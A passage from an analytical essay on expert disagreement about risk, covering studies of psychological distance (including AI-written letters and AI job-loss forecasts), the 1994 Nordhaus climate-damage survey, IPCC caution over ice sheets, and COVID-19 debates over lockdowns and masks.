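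In two experiments, people who focused on distant effects of climate change relied more on their scepticism when they judged the risk and decided whether to support action, while those who focused on close effects relied more on their fear. Making climate change feel closer would therefore do little to increase support for action among people who aren't afraid of it.

This may answer the earlier objection to the distance explanation, that a bias everyone shares can't divide people. Two researchers might be equally afraid of an AI catastrophe while only one doubts the arguments for it. If the catastrophe feels remote to both, they will judge it by the arguments and disagree, but if it feels close, they will rely on their fear and agree. A sense of distance they share can therefore still affect whether they disagree.

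But the evidence for this is thin. Brügger and colleagues found the result for fear only when they measured how afraid people said they were, not when they tried to make people more or less afraid. People who say they are afraid of climate change probably differ from others in many ways, and any of those differences could explain the result. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025) suggests that people's values also affect how they respond to information that makes climate change feel closer.

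### Letters from 2050

Other researchers emphasise personal relevance. Sinclair et al. (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, argue that people may do more about climate change once they recognise that it matters to them and to those around them. A child's future, for example, is highly relevant to a parent.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, tried to use this. They gave American parents one of three texts about life in 2050: a factual report, an AI-written letter from a stranger, or an AI-written letter from their own child as an adult. The program that wrote the child's letter was given the child's name, age and gender, and where the child lived. Every text described one future in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it hadn't.

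Both letters made parents feel more empathy for people living in 2050. But their support for a package of climate policies was within 0.05 points, on a seven-point scale, of that among parents who read the report. Donations to a tree-planting charity were 3 to 4 percentage points higher, but that difference could have been due to chance. The child's letter worked no better than the stranger's.

This isn't a clean test, because the letters didn't noticeably change social distance or uncertainty, the two kinds of distance that Powdthavee and colleagues measured. They also analysed only the 1,654 parents who had read about both futures, out of 2,422 who passed their other checks. More parents met this condition in the report group than in either letter group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. The letters also had the unwelcome effect of making the good future seem less likely,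 by 0.3 to 0.4 points out of seven.

### Changing the date of an AI risk

*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test on AI, an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. One group read that this would happen in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group read no forecast.

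Earlier dates did not generally make people more worried about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the results for the three forecasts, reading a forecast made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change which policies they supported.

According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the only date that significantly raised worry about job loss was 2060, the most distant. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more believable. The survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. Participants also hardly changed their own estimates of when jobs would disappear, so many probably never felt that the danger was close. The experiment shows that announcing an early date doesn't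 win support, but it didn't test what would happen if people believed the date.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Staff of the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, led the paper. Participants saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to what feels concrete and immediate.

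But jobs, children and extinction differ in many ways besides distance, and the rest of the ranking doesn't fit the conclusion well. Messages about inequality also did poorly, although inequality is a familiar problem, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines have the same limitation, because participants read about different harms rather than one harm at different distances.

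### Writing a disaster into one's own life

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made risks feel closer with a program that helps people write a story about their own life after something has gone wrong. A participant fills in a form about their circumstances. The program uses the answers to write an opening, predict how the event would affect that person, and plan a plot. The participant then continues the story. Whenever they pause, a language model suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore.

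In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, the story was about a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. In the other, with 894 participants, it was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. Writing took six or seven minutes.

Each experiment had two control groups. The first read a story by experts in the same field, either one about a girl's recovery from cancer thanks to a new treatment or one from a NATO workshop about a satellite attack. This comparison shows whether writing a personal story has more effect than reading an ordinary one. But writing with an AI program for several minutes might make people more engaged, or more eager to please the researchers, whatever the subject. The second control group therefore used the same program to write about something irrelevant, either meeting a celebrity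 or hearing sounds turn into colours.

The table shows how much higher the people who wrote about the risk scored than each control group, in standard deviations.

| | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Felt closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Felt closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
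| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

The two experiments had almost the same effect on how close the risk felt, but very different effects on support. An effect of 0.54 means the average person who wrote about a satellite attack supported satellite security more strongly than about 71% of those who read the expert story did. For science funding, the figure was about 56%.

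Subtracting one row from another also lets us compare the two control groups. People who read the cancer story felt 0.44 standard deviations closer to science funding than people who wrote about celebrities or colours, but their support was 0.06 lower, which is practically no difference. Evidently, a fairly large increase in closeness can leave support unchanged.

### Did closeness cause the change?

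Ashkinaze and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the change in support came through closeness. The method multiplies two numbers: how much the writing raised closeness, and how much more support people expressed for each extra unit of closeness. For science funding, compared with unrelated writing, this gives:

**0.80 × 0.41 ≈ 0.33**

The 0.80 is a causal effect because participants were chosen at random to write about the risk, but the 0.41 is only a correlation because how close people felt was not randomly assigned. Someone who already supports science funding may find it easier to imagine how cuts would hurt them. Participants also answered both sets of questions in one sitting, so their support could have influenced how close they said they felt.

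The questions about closeness and support also overlapped. The closeness questions asked whether the issue felt relevant to the participant's life, and the support questions included how much American science had benefited them personally. The overlap can't explain the whole satellite result, because people who wrote about the attack also wanted more spending and were more willing to vote against cuts.

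The figure of 0.33 is hard to reconcile with the results. Support for science funding rose by only 0.10 in total, so if closeness raised it by 0.33, something else about the exercise must have lowered it by 0.23. That could have happened, since some participants said they had become absorbed in their own medical predicament and lost sight of science funding as a policy. But closeness may instead have had a much smaller effect than the analysis implies.

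A hidden influence on both closeness and support would have to be fairly strong to reduce the estimates to zero. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated that it would have to create a correlation of about 0.4 between the unexplained parts of closeness and support in the science experiment, and about 0.6 in the satellite experiment. This calculation doesn't rule out the possibility that support caused closeness.

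People may also have changed their minds because they learned something. When participants described what had worked in the satellite exercise, about 35% of the substantive answers were about discovering how much of daily life, including card payments, depends on satellites. Someone who realises that an attack could stop them from buying groceries has a better idea of how large the harm would be. They would then use a larger figure for its size in the formula for comparing harms, so it is reasonable for them to support more spending.

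The same problem affects real disasters. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of Australians who were very concerned about climate change rose from 24% to 42%, and Newell attributes the increase largely to the bushfires of 2019–20. The fires made climate change feel close, but they were also evidence of what it can do. Newell doubts that describing the greater concern as a fall in psychological distance adds anything to the explanation.

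### What this suggests about experts

Experts already know their subject well, so the exercise's effect on people familiar with the topic is relevant here. In the science experiment, among the 488 participants who rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7, writing the story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert story and by 0.21 compared with unrelated writing. Among the 519 who gave a higher rating, both effects on support were near zero, even though these people felt closer to the issue, by 0.16 and 0.52.

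In the satellite experiment, support also rose among participants more familiar with the topic, but by less than among the others. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that closeness changes people's attitudes more when they are not yet settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology was a better predictor of people's views on it. However, the experiments differed in other ways, and the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

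AI researchers probably have more settled opinions about AI than most people have about science funding. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration barely changed their views over eight weeks of debate. So an AI ethics researcher who wrote a story about living through a machine takeover might find it vivid and still want to work on bias, and a safety researcher who wrote about losing a job to a biased hiring system might also keep their priorities.

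This is a guess, because no expert took part. "More familiar" meant only a rating of 3 or higher out of 7, which someone could choose after reading a few news articles. Experts might also react to the details differently. Participants most often complained that the satellite story was implausible, and one called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". An expert would find more to object to in a story about AI, but might be more impressed by one with no obvious mistakes.

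Participants in the As-If Machine experiments wrote about one risk and then answered questions about it. To learn about the split, researchers would also have to ask experts to choose between harms, because a good story about bias or extinction could make an expert want more done about that harm without changing which of the two they put first.

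## How experts disagreed about distant climate damage

Experts judged the same distant harm from climate change, mostly from the same published research, but gave very different answers. In a survey published in 1994, natural scientists expected about nine times as much economic damage from 3°C of warming as mainstream economists did. Climate scientists later disagreed about what to tell the public when nobody could calculate how fast an ice sheet might collapse.

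### Nordhaus's survey

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, built DICE, an influential model that weighs the damage from warming against the cost of preventing it. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he interviewed experts about that damage. The 19 participants included Nordhaus himself, according to *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (Keen, Lenton and colleagues, 2021). Ten were economists, eight of whom worked mainly outside environmental economics. Four were other social scientists, and five were natural scientists or engineers.

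Nordhaus asked the experts to estimate how much smaller warming would make the world economy in three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. For each, they gave a best guess, a low figure that the damage had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. One scientist refused, marvelling that economists could "translate a single global number", the average temperature, into an economic loss.

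In *Climate Change Policy*, Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) published the other 18 participants' answers for two of the scenarios. Schneider, a climatologist, had taken part in the survey. The table shows the average best guess in each group.

| Group | Loss from 3°C by 2090 | Loss from 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
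| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 participants | 3.6% | 10.4% |

Keen and colleagues say the scientists expected 30 times as much damage as the mainstream economists did. But the sentence they quote from Nordhaus appears to be about the chance of a calamity, and the two groups' best guesses of the damage differ by a factor of nine or ten.

Even that ratio is fragile, because so few people answered. The scientists' average comes from only two people, who expected losses of 21% and 5% from 3°C of warming. The environmental economists' average comes from three, who answered 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. A person's discipline gave some indication of their answer but didn't reliably predict it, since the second-highest estimate came from an environmental economist and was about three times that of one of the scientists.

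Most participants expected little damage. Nordhaus calculated that the median loss from 3°C of warming would reduce yearly growth in income per person from about 1.50% to 1.485%. But optimists and pessimists mostly agreed that their best guesses were more likely to be much too low than much too high. When Roughgarden and Schneider combined all the answers, they found a more than 10% chance that 3°C of warming would cost over a tenth of the world economy.

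### What drove the gap

Participants in Nordhaus's survey estimated only one term in the formula for comparing harms, the size of the harm. They all judged the same warming on the same date, so different views about timing could not explain their disagreement. Neither could discounting, because Nordhaus asked for the loss in that year, not its value today.

One likely cause is that economists and natural scientists started from different ideas of the damage. In 1991 Nordhaus divided the American economy by how much each part depends on the weather. About 3% of output came from very sensitive industries such as farming, 10% from moderately sensitive ones, and 87% from industries that climate change would hardly affect, including manufacturing and finance. From this he estimated that 3°C of warming would reduce national income by a quarter of 1%. He suggested raising the figure to about 1%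 to allow for everything left out, and called the adjustment "purely ad hoc".

Someone who starts from how heat affects the body will find such figures hard to believe. Once heat and humidity pass a certain point, people cannot cool themselves by sweating, and even a healthy person dies within hours. Keen and colleagues cite research suggesting that 3.8°C of warming would make Jakarta permanently that hot. They also point out that fires and floods damage factories as well as farms, and that a factory produces nothing without workers, power and materials.

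Economists could reply that people adapt, since farmers can change crops and countries can import what they no longer grow. Keen and colleagues acknowledge that models that include these adjustments produce lower estimates, but they doubt that trade would help much if every region were in trouble at once. Most of the economists were not climate specialists, but the scientists were also outside their field when they estimated losses as a percentage of world output.

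The experts' damage estimates differed partly because their values did. One economist gave no weight to the mere existence of species, saying "I don't care about ants except for drugs." Another participant worried that losing genetic diversity would make tropical countries poorer. Leaving out the four most extreme answers, Roughgarden and Schneider found that people who expected more damage also tended to place more of it outside the national accounts, which record ordinary income. Two experts could therefore expect the same forests to die but report different losses because they disagreed about what a forest is worth.

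The experts also read the same evidence differently. Nordhaus later left out *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, from DICE's estimate of damage. He cited a 2008 review led by Timothy Lenton, a climate scientist, to support this choice, but Lenton's team had warned that several systems could reach such a threshold this century. According to Keen and colleagues, who include Lenton, Nordhaus mistook the time the Greenland ice sheet would take to melt *after* crossing its threshold for the time *before* it could cross. If they are right, this part of the disagreement was a mistake that the two sides could have settled by talking.

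Close ties among the researchers may also have played a part. Richard Tol, an economist who produced several of the estimates, described them as "a reasonably small and close-knit community" that might be prone to groupthink. Critics have said much the same about AI safety. No one has measured how much each of these causes contributed to the gap in the 1994 survey, and its 18 answers are too few to separate their effects.

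### How extreme answers change a policy

A few high damage estimates can greatly change the recommended policy. With Nordhaus's estimate of the damage, the recommended tax in DICE was about $5 per ton of carbon in 1995. Roughgarden and Schneider ran the model 1,000 times, each time drawing the damage at random from the range of the experts' answers. The median recommended tax was $23, the average was $40, and one run in 20 gave a tax of at least $193.

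Nordhaus had also tested DICE with a range of damage estimates, but he ignored the three highest and three lowest answers in the survey. Statisticians often do this to keep a few odd results from distorting an average. Here it removed every natural scientist who had given a figure. The recommended tax depended partly on whether he treated these scientists as outliers or as the people who understood the danger, which is a choice about evidence standards.

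Time discounting also mattered. Halving the model's rate of pure time preference, from 3% to 1.5% a year, increased Roughgarden and Schneider's recommended emission cuts more than replacing the experts' middle damage estimates with their high ones did. In the AI dispute, plausible discount rates matter far less than the disagreement about probability. Discounting matters relatively more for climate because the damage builds up over centuries and the experts' estimates of it are closer together.

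### Economists since 1994

In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals. It asked them about Nordhaus's first scenario, 3°C of warming by 2090. On average they expected a loss of about 10% of world output, much closer to the natural scientists' 13% in 1994 than to the mainstream economists' 1.5%. They also put the chance of a catastrophic result at more than 20%.

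The 2015 survey was limited to people who had studied climate change, whereas most of the economists in Nordhaus's 1994 survey had other specialities. The difference in results therefore does not show that economists as a whole changed their minds. It is fairer to compare the 2015 results with those of the environmental economists in the 1994 survey, whose answers averaged 6.6%.

In a larger survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), 738 of the 2,169 economists invited replied. They widely agreed that cutting net emissions to zero by mid-century would probably be worth the cost. But estimates of the damage vary greatly. In 2018 Nordhaus put the loss from 3°C at 2.1% of world income, while another team of economists had projected a 23% loss by 2100 if emissions continued unchecked.

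Economists also disagree among themselves about how to treat extreme risks. The Intercept reported that Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern have criticised models like DICE for neglecting these risks. Martin Weitzman's "Dismal Theorem" holds that very unlikely disasters can make a society's expected loss indefinitely large, which makes the usual comparison of costs and benefits impossible. Nordhaus (2010) responded in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Both men were economists, so differences between disciplines cannot explain their dispute.

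### A number left out

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock well below sea level. Floating ice shelves at its edges hold it back, and if warm water thins them, the ice behind flows faster into the sea. A complete collapse could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres, probably over centuries or longer.

This posed a problem for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, as it prepared its 2007 report. Satellites had shown parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than scientists' models predicted. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction*, describe four options the authors had:

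1. They could use the models anyway and explain their faults.
2. They could present several rough estimates made in other ways.
3. They could calculate the rest of the rise and call it a probable minimum.
4. They could calculate the rest and assume that the ice would keep flowing at roughly its recent rate.

They chose the last, which gave a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. This range excluded rapid changes in ice flow. Richard Alley, a glaciologist and one of the report's lead authors, said people had urged the authors to extrapolate, but "we don't know enough to give an answer".

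In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, objected that the public would take the figures as a forecast of the total rise in sea level. He noted that many news reports already said scientists had lowered their predictions. The figures' authors had meant to express ignorance, but readers who skipped the caveat would infer that the ice sheets were safe.

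Hansen offered an illustration. Suppose melting ice sheets add 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubles every decade. By 2095 they will have added:

**1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 centimetres**

If they instead add 1 centimetre every decade, the total will be 9 centimetres. After 20 years the two totals are only 3 and 2 centimetres, so early measurements barely help to show which assumption is right. Hansen could not prove that the melting would double every ten years, but he was confident that this assumption was better than a constant rate.

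Other researchers, commenting on the climate science blog RealClimate (2008), agreed that very fast rises deserved study, but thought it wrong to present Hansen's hypothesis as an established theory before anyone had tested it.

### Reticence and least drama

Hansen thought "scientific reticence" kept worried colleagues from speaking publicly. In a court case over car emissions, a lawyer challenged him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that sea level was likely to rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Hansen could not think of one on the spot, though many had told him privately that they were deeply concerned. He also recalled that people who called an early warning about West Antarctica alarmist had seemed more authoritative, and that cautious scientists had done better at getting funding.

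Hansen compared this to temporal discounting. A scientist who raises a false alarm may look foolish next year, while one who misses a real danger may not be found out for decades. Hansen's evidence was mostly personal experience, and he admitted that he could not prove the effect. He proposed that a separate panel report plainly on the danger from ice sheets, but he wanted the IPCC to remain cautious, since its caution gave its conclusions authority.

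In 2013 Brysse and colleagues made the broader claim that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Scientists who do this miss more real dangers, as in Douglas's example of toxic chemicals.

Their main evidence came from comparing forecasts with results. In 2001 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Arctic sea ice also shrank faster than the models predicted. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that scientists' best guesses for many outcomes were worse than those the IPCC published.

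Brysse and colleagues found similar reluctance where there was little political pressure, so political attacks on climate scientists may not fully explain their caution. In the 1980s, for example, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too spectacular.

Still, the case for a general bias is weaker than these examples suggest. The examples cover only a few aspects of the climate, and some of the reviews that Brysse and colleagues cite use much the same data. The error alone also doesn't establish why a forecast was too low. Several scientists who wrote the 2007 report said in interviews that leaving out the ice flow was the best judgement possible at the time.

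### When warnings went too far

Some forecasts have overstated the danger. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed. The 2007 report was too cautious about ice sheets, but it exaggerated the threat to Himalayan glaciers, saying they could disappear by 2035. The IPCC had to withdraw that claim in 2010.

Alexis Berg, a Harvard researcher, rejected a *New York Times* article's claim that climate scientists had badly underestimated the problem. Reviewing the article for Science Feedback, a site where scientists check claims in the media, Berg wrote that the scientists' projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

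Brysse and colleagues describe how NASA scientists warned in February 1992 that a hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. The end of the winter was unexpectedly warm, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, a hole did form over the Arctic.

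A 30% chance of a hole would have justified the warning, even though no hole would appear in seven out of ten such cases. But the critics judged NASA by the single outcome, which gave the scientists good reason to be quieter next time. Anyone who warns of an AI catastrophe or predicts that a new hiring system will be biased risks being judged the same way.

### Putting numbers on what nobody can model

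Researchers can also ask experts for probabilities and test how good each expert is at giving them. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) did this with 22 ice-sheet specialists in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. The specialists first answered questions whose answers the researchers already knew. The combined forecast then gave more weight to specialists who had judged their own uncertainty accurately.

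If the world warmed by 5°C by 2100, the combined median estimate was that ice sheets would add 51 centimetres to sea level, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. With other causes included, the total rise had a 5% chance of exceeding 2 metres. The 2007 report contained nothing that would help a city plan for a rise that large.

Testing experts in this way is better than treating them all alike, but it does not show how well they can predict unprecedented events. Someone who knows how uncertain recent measurements are may still be overconfident about how an ice sheet will behave in conditions nobody has observed. The same doubt applies to superforecasters' predictions about AI.

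By its 2021 report, the IPCC had begun to include such outcomes. For very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, but added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out because scientists understand the ice sheets too poorly. The IPCC calls such possibilities *low-likelihood, high-impact* outcomes. Engineers of a coastal nuclear power station can plan for the higher figure, while the owner of a beach café can rely on the likely range.

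### What carries over to AI

People who assess AI face the same choice the IPCC faced in its 2007 report. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that nobody can estimate the chance of extinction well enough to base policy on it. But if an official report therefore gives no figure, some readers will assume that the danger is negligible, just as newspapers took 59 centimetres as the worst case. A possible compromise is the IPCC's later practice of describing the extreme outcome and saying how poorly anyone understands it.

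The 1994 survey also suggests that a person's training may influence how they estimate harm from AI. An engineer may begin with what a system could do, an economist with how people would adapt, and a sociologist with who would suffer. But Nordhaus's participants also differed widely within disciplines, so it is better to ask experts what they think and why than to infer their views from their field.

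It is harder to say how caution would affect AI researchers' warnings. If they value restraint as climate scientists do, their published warnings will be too mild. But Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high estimate of risk can be a sign of commitment within AI safety, which would make warnings too strong. Both could be true of different groups, and comparing old forecasts with later events would help test this.

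The comparison with AI breaks down because climate scientists have evidence that AI researchers lack. They have a physical theory that they have tested for more than a century, and they can study how the Earth behaved before people kept records. About three million years ago, for example, the world was 2 to 3°C warmer than now and the sea was roughly 25 metres higher. Climate scientists still argue about how quickly the ice would melt, but they know that ice sheets shrink when the world warms. AI researchers have no earlier period to study in which machines became more capable than people.

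They also lack a common measure like temperature. Nordhaus could tell every participant to assume 3°C of warming by 2090, so they had only the damage to argue about. The closest equivalent for AI is the adversarial collaboration's question that assumed the discovery of AI that can copy itself and avoid being switched off. Even under that assumption, the concerned participants and the sceptics differed by a factor of 25, more than twice the gap between Nordhaus's scientists and mainstream economists.

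## How experts disagreed about COVID-19, a threat weeks away

In March 2020, epidemiologists looking at the same figures disagreed in public about whether governments knew enough about COVID-19 to close schools and businesses. The disease had already overwhelmed hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy, and it was beginning to kill people in the experts' own countries. The threat was too close for distance in time to explain their disagreement, though distance might help explain a split over a catastrophe expected in 2045.

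### Two articles in March 2020

In *A fiasco in the making?*, published on 17 March, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis (2020) called the data on infections "utterly unreliable". The United States had recorded 68 deaths by then. Most countries were testing few people, mainly the very ill, and nobody knew whether they were finding one infection in three or one in 300. The World Health Organization (WHO) had reported that 3.4% of known patients died, but this figure left out infections too mild to be noticed.

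Ioannidis thought the best evidence came from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where officials had tested everybody. Seven of about 700 infected people had died, or 1%, but most of the passengers were elderly. When he adjusted for the ages of Americans, the fatality rate fell to 0.125%. Because seven deaths is a tiny sample, he widened his estimate to a range of 0.05% to 1%. At the bottom of that range COVID-19 would be less deadly than seasonal flu, and he compared a world in lockdown to an elephant that jumps off a cliff to escape a house cat.

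As an illustration, he supposed that the virus infected 1% of Americans and killed 0.3% of them:

**330 million × 1% × 0.3% ≈ 10,000 deaths**

He wrote that without a test for the new virus, doctors might have attributed these deaths to a slightly bad flu season. He wanted governments to test random samples of the population regularly, and worried that months of lockdown could lead to financial crisis, unrest or war.

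The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch (2020) answered a day later in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed that the number of infections and the risk of dying were both uncertain. But the number of severe cases is the product of the two, and doctors in Italy and Wuhan could see how large it was. If testing had missed most infections, each one was less dangerous than it seemed, but there were many more of them. If the United States had as many critical cases per person as Wuhan did at its peak, they would have filled every intensive care bed in the country.

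Lipsitch also argued that the virus would keep spreading. Each infected person passed it to about two others, so an uncontrolled epidemic would stop permanently only once nearly half the population was immune. The table combines his figure with Ioannidis's range of fatality rates.

| Share of Americans infected | Deaths at 0.05% | Deaths at 0.3% | Deaths at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,650 | 9,900 | 33,000 |
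| 50% | 82,500 | 495,000 | 1,650,000 |

Ioannidis wrote mostly about the fatality rate, for which his highest estimate was 20 times his lowest. But the share of people infected mattered even more, and his illustration assumed that it would stay at 1%. He mentioned a scenario in which 60% of the world caught the virus and more than 40 million people died, but said he did not espouse it.

The two men also disagreed about how much harm waiting for better data would do. People typically needed intensive care about three weeks after catching the virus. If infections doubled every week, a government that waited for its hospitals to fill would then have eight times as many new infections as when those patients caught the virus. Random testing would have been useful, but a government that did nothing else until the results arrived would have faced a much larger epidemic.

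By the end of 2020 the United States had recorded 336,802 COVID-19 deaths, according to the count used to check experts' forecasts in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022). That is more than 30 times the 10,000 deaths in Ioannidis's illustration, even with months of restrictions. He had not offered the 10,000 as a forecast, and he was right that the 3.4% figure was misleading. But Lipsitch was right that a government could act sensibly without knowing the fatality rate.

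### Two traditions in epidemiology

In *Models v. Evidence* (May 2020), the philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller traced the disagreement to two traditions in epidemiology. Public health epidemiologists study how diseases spread through populations, using mathematical models and whatever data they can get, from genetics to the history of earlier outbreaks. Clinical epidemiologists advise doctors on treatment. They put most trust in *randomised controlled trials* because many promising treatments turn out to be useless or harmful. In these trials, researchers assign treatments at random so that the groups being compared are otherwise alike. Fuller placed Ioannidis in the clinical tradition, which is closely related to the *evidence-based medicine* movement.

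Fuller wanted scientists to borrow from both traditions. He recommended "acting with one hand while collecting more information with the other" (quoted in Dinerstein, *Coronavirus*, 2020).

Lipsitch and Ioannidis both replied in Boston Review, which had published the essay, and neither fully accepted its diagnosis. Lipsitch thought the real difference was about when to act. Insisting on trials makes sense when choosing heart drugs, but nobody can run one before deciding how to respond to a growing epidemic. He wanted decisions to depend on both the strength of the evidence and the harm of being wrong in each direction, which is the argument from inductive risk.

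Ioannidis agreed about the principle. In the reply, which the blog post *Professor John Ioannidis Reviews the Totality of the Evidence on Covid-19* (2020) quotes at length, he wrote that if 50 million lives were at risk, anyone who practised evidence-based medicine would shut the world for a month or two. He also said that lockdown had been justified at first. His doubts came from what he called his "infectious disease side". He argued that a virus that infected almost everyone and killed one in thirty should have caused perhaps millions of deaths by mid-March, which had not happened. This was a theoretical argument about how epidemics grow, so it fits poorly with Fuller's picture of him as a man who distrusts theory.

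Ioannidis was also willing to use models when the harm came from lockdowns. *The case against lockdown* (Carrigan, 2021) reproduces his list of predictions, which included 75,000 extra American "deaths of despair" over ten years and 1.4 million extra deaths from tuberculosis by 2025. Ioannidis hoped these would prove as wrong as some of the predictions about COVID-19 had been. He doubted the immediate danger but warned about harms years away, many of them in poorer countries, which we would not expect from psychological distance.

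Even so, belonging to a tradition seems to have mattered socially. Naked Capitalism's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* (2024) describes a video call in which several scientists advised Britain's prime minister. During the call, one expert messaged, "Who is this fuckwitt?", evidently meaning Carl Heneghan, director of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. The two experts who disagreed with him were infectious disease modellers.

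In a 2021 letter printed in Issues in Science and Technology's *A Veneer of Objectivity*, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh listed several other reasons why experts disagreed during the pandemic. Some strayed outside their field, and some mainly believed and shared what came from their own network. The letter also described "policy proxy wars", in which people who disagree about values argue about the evidence instead. An outsider would find these causes hard to tell apart, because in each case the expert says the other side has misread the science.

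### Masks and the air

The argument about face masks was closer to Fuller's description. In *Arguments about face masks and Covid-19 reflect broader methodologic debates within medical science*, Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2021) observed that people who said there was "no scientific evidence" for masks meant there were no randomised trials. Their opponents considered all the evidence together and concluded that masks saved lives.

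A review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, shows how much this choice mattered. When the pandemic began, its reviewers quickly updated their 2011 study of ways to stop respiratory viruses. According to *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, the update excluded all evidence on masks except 14 randomised trials. Most studied healthcare workers. Only one studied members of the public trying to prevent infection in the community, and it was not about COVID-19. The reviewers concluded that no firm evidence showed masks worked, and asked for larger trials.

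In *Face coverings for the public*, Greenhalgh (2020) defended masks with laboratory science, models, case studies and comparisons between places with different rules. Her critics accused her of ignoring the harm masks might do and of misusing the precautionary principle, the idea that people may act against a serious danger before they have proof. Greenhalgh had written one of the best-known textbooks on evidence-based medicine, so an expert's tradition did not determine which side they took.

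The best argument for waiting came from hydroxychloroquine, a malaria medicine that many people wanted doctors to prescribe early in the pandemic. Leading American scientists insisted on trials first, and the trials showed that it harmed COVID-19 patients without helping them. Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, asked why masks should not have to meet the same standard. One answer is that the wrong drug can kill a patient, while a useless mask is mostly a nuisance. That justifies recommending masks on weaker evidence, but a law that forces everyone to wear them is a greater burden and needs a stronger justification.

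Trials of masks are also hard to interpret. If a mask reduces the wearer's risk by 30%, but only half of the people told to wear one do so properly, the group's risk falls by only 15%. In a trial of 6,000 people, about the size of the Danish trial that Matthews discussed, 60 of the 3,000 people without masks (2%) might catch the virus. The mask group would then have 51 cases, and chance alone often produces a difference of nine. Such a trial also would not measure any protection that masks give to people near the wearer.

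Scientists were also arguing about how the virus travelled. If it moved mainly in droplets that soon fall to the ground, keeping a short distance apart would prevent most infections. If it also floated in fine particles, people could catch it across a badly ventilated room. In December 2020, Cowling and Leung wrote in *Face masks and COVID-19* that experts agreed long, close contact was dangerous but still disagreed about spread over longer distances. They also criticised the WHO for wavering over masks until June, when it advised governments to encourage them in certain settings.

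Later evidence supported the experts who had argued from mechanism. In 2022 the review *Face masks to prevent transmission of respiratory infections* described airborne spread as the main route of transmission. It also cited an analysis of 172 articles in which wearing a mask consistently reduced the spread of infection.

The evidence on mask mandates is still disputed. *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections*, a sceptical review from 2024, found too little evidence to justify even strongly recommending masks to the public. It said that masks might work for people who wear them properly, but that mandates that fail in practice could not be justified. This argument is weaker than it looks, because few trials exist and a legal requirement may lead more people to wear masks than a researcher's request does. The New Atlantis' *The Masking Debate We Didn’t Have* criticises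 both supporters and critics of mandates for treating the question as purely scientific. No trial can show how much inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent an infection.

### Who should bear the cost

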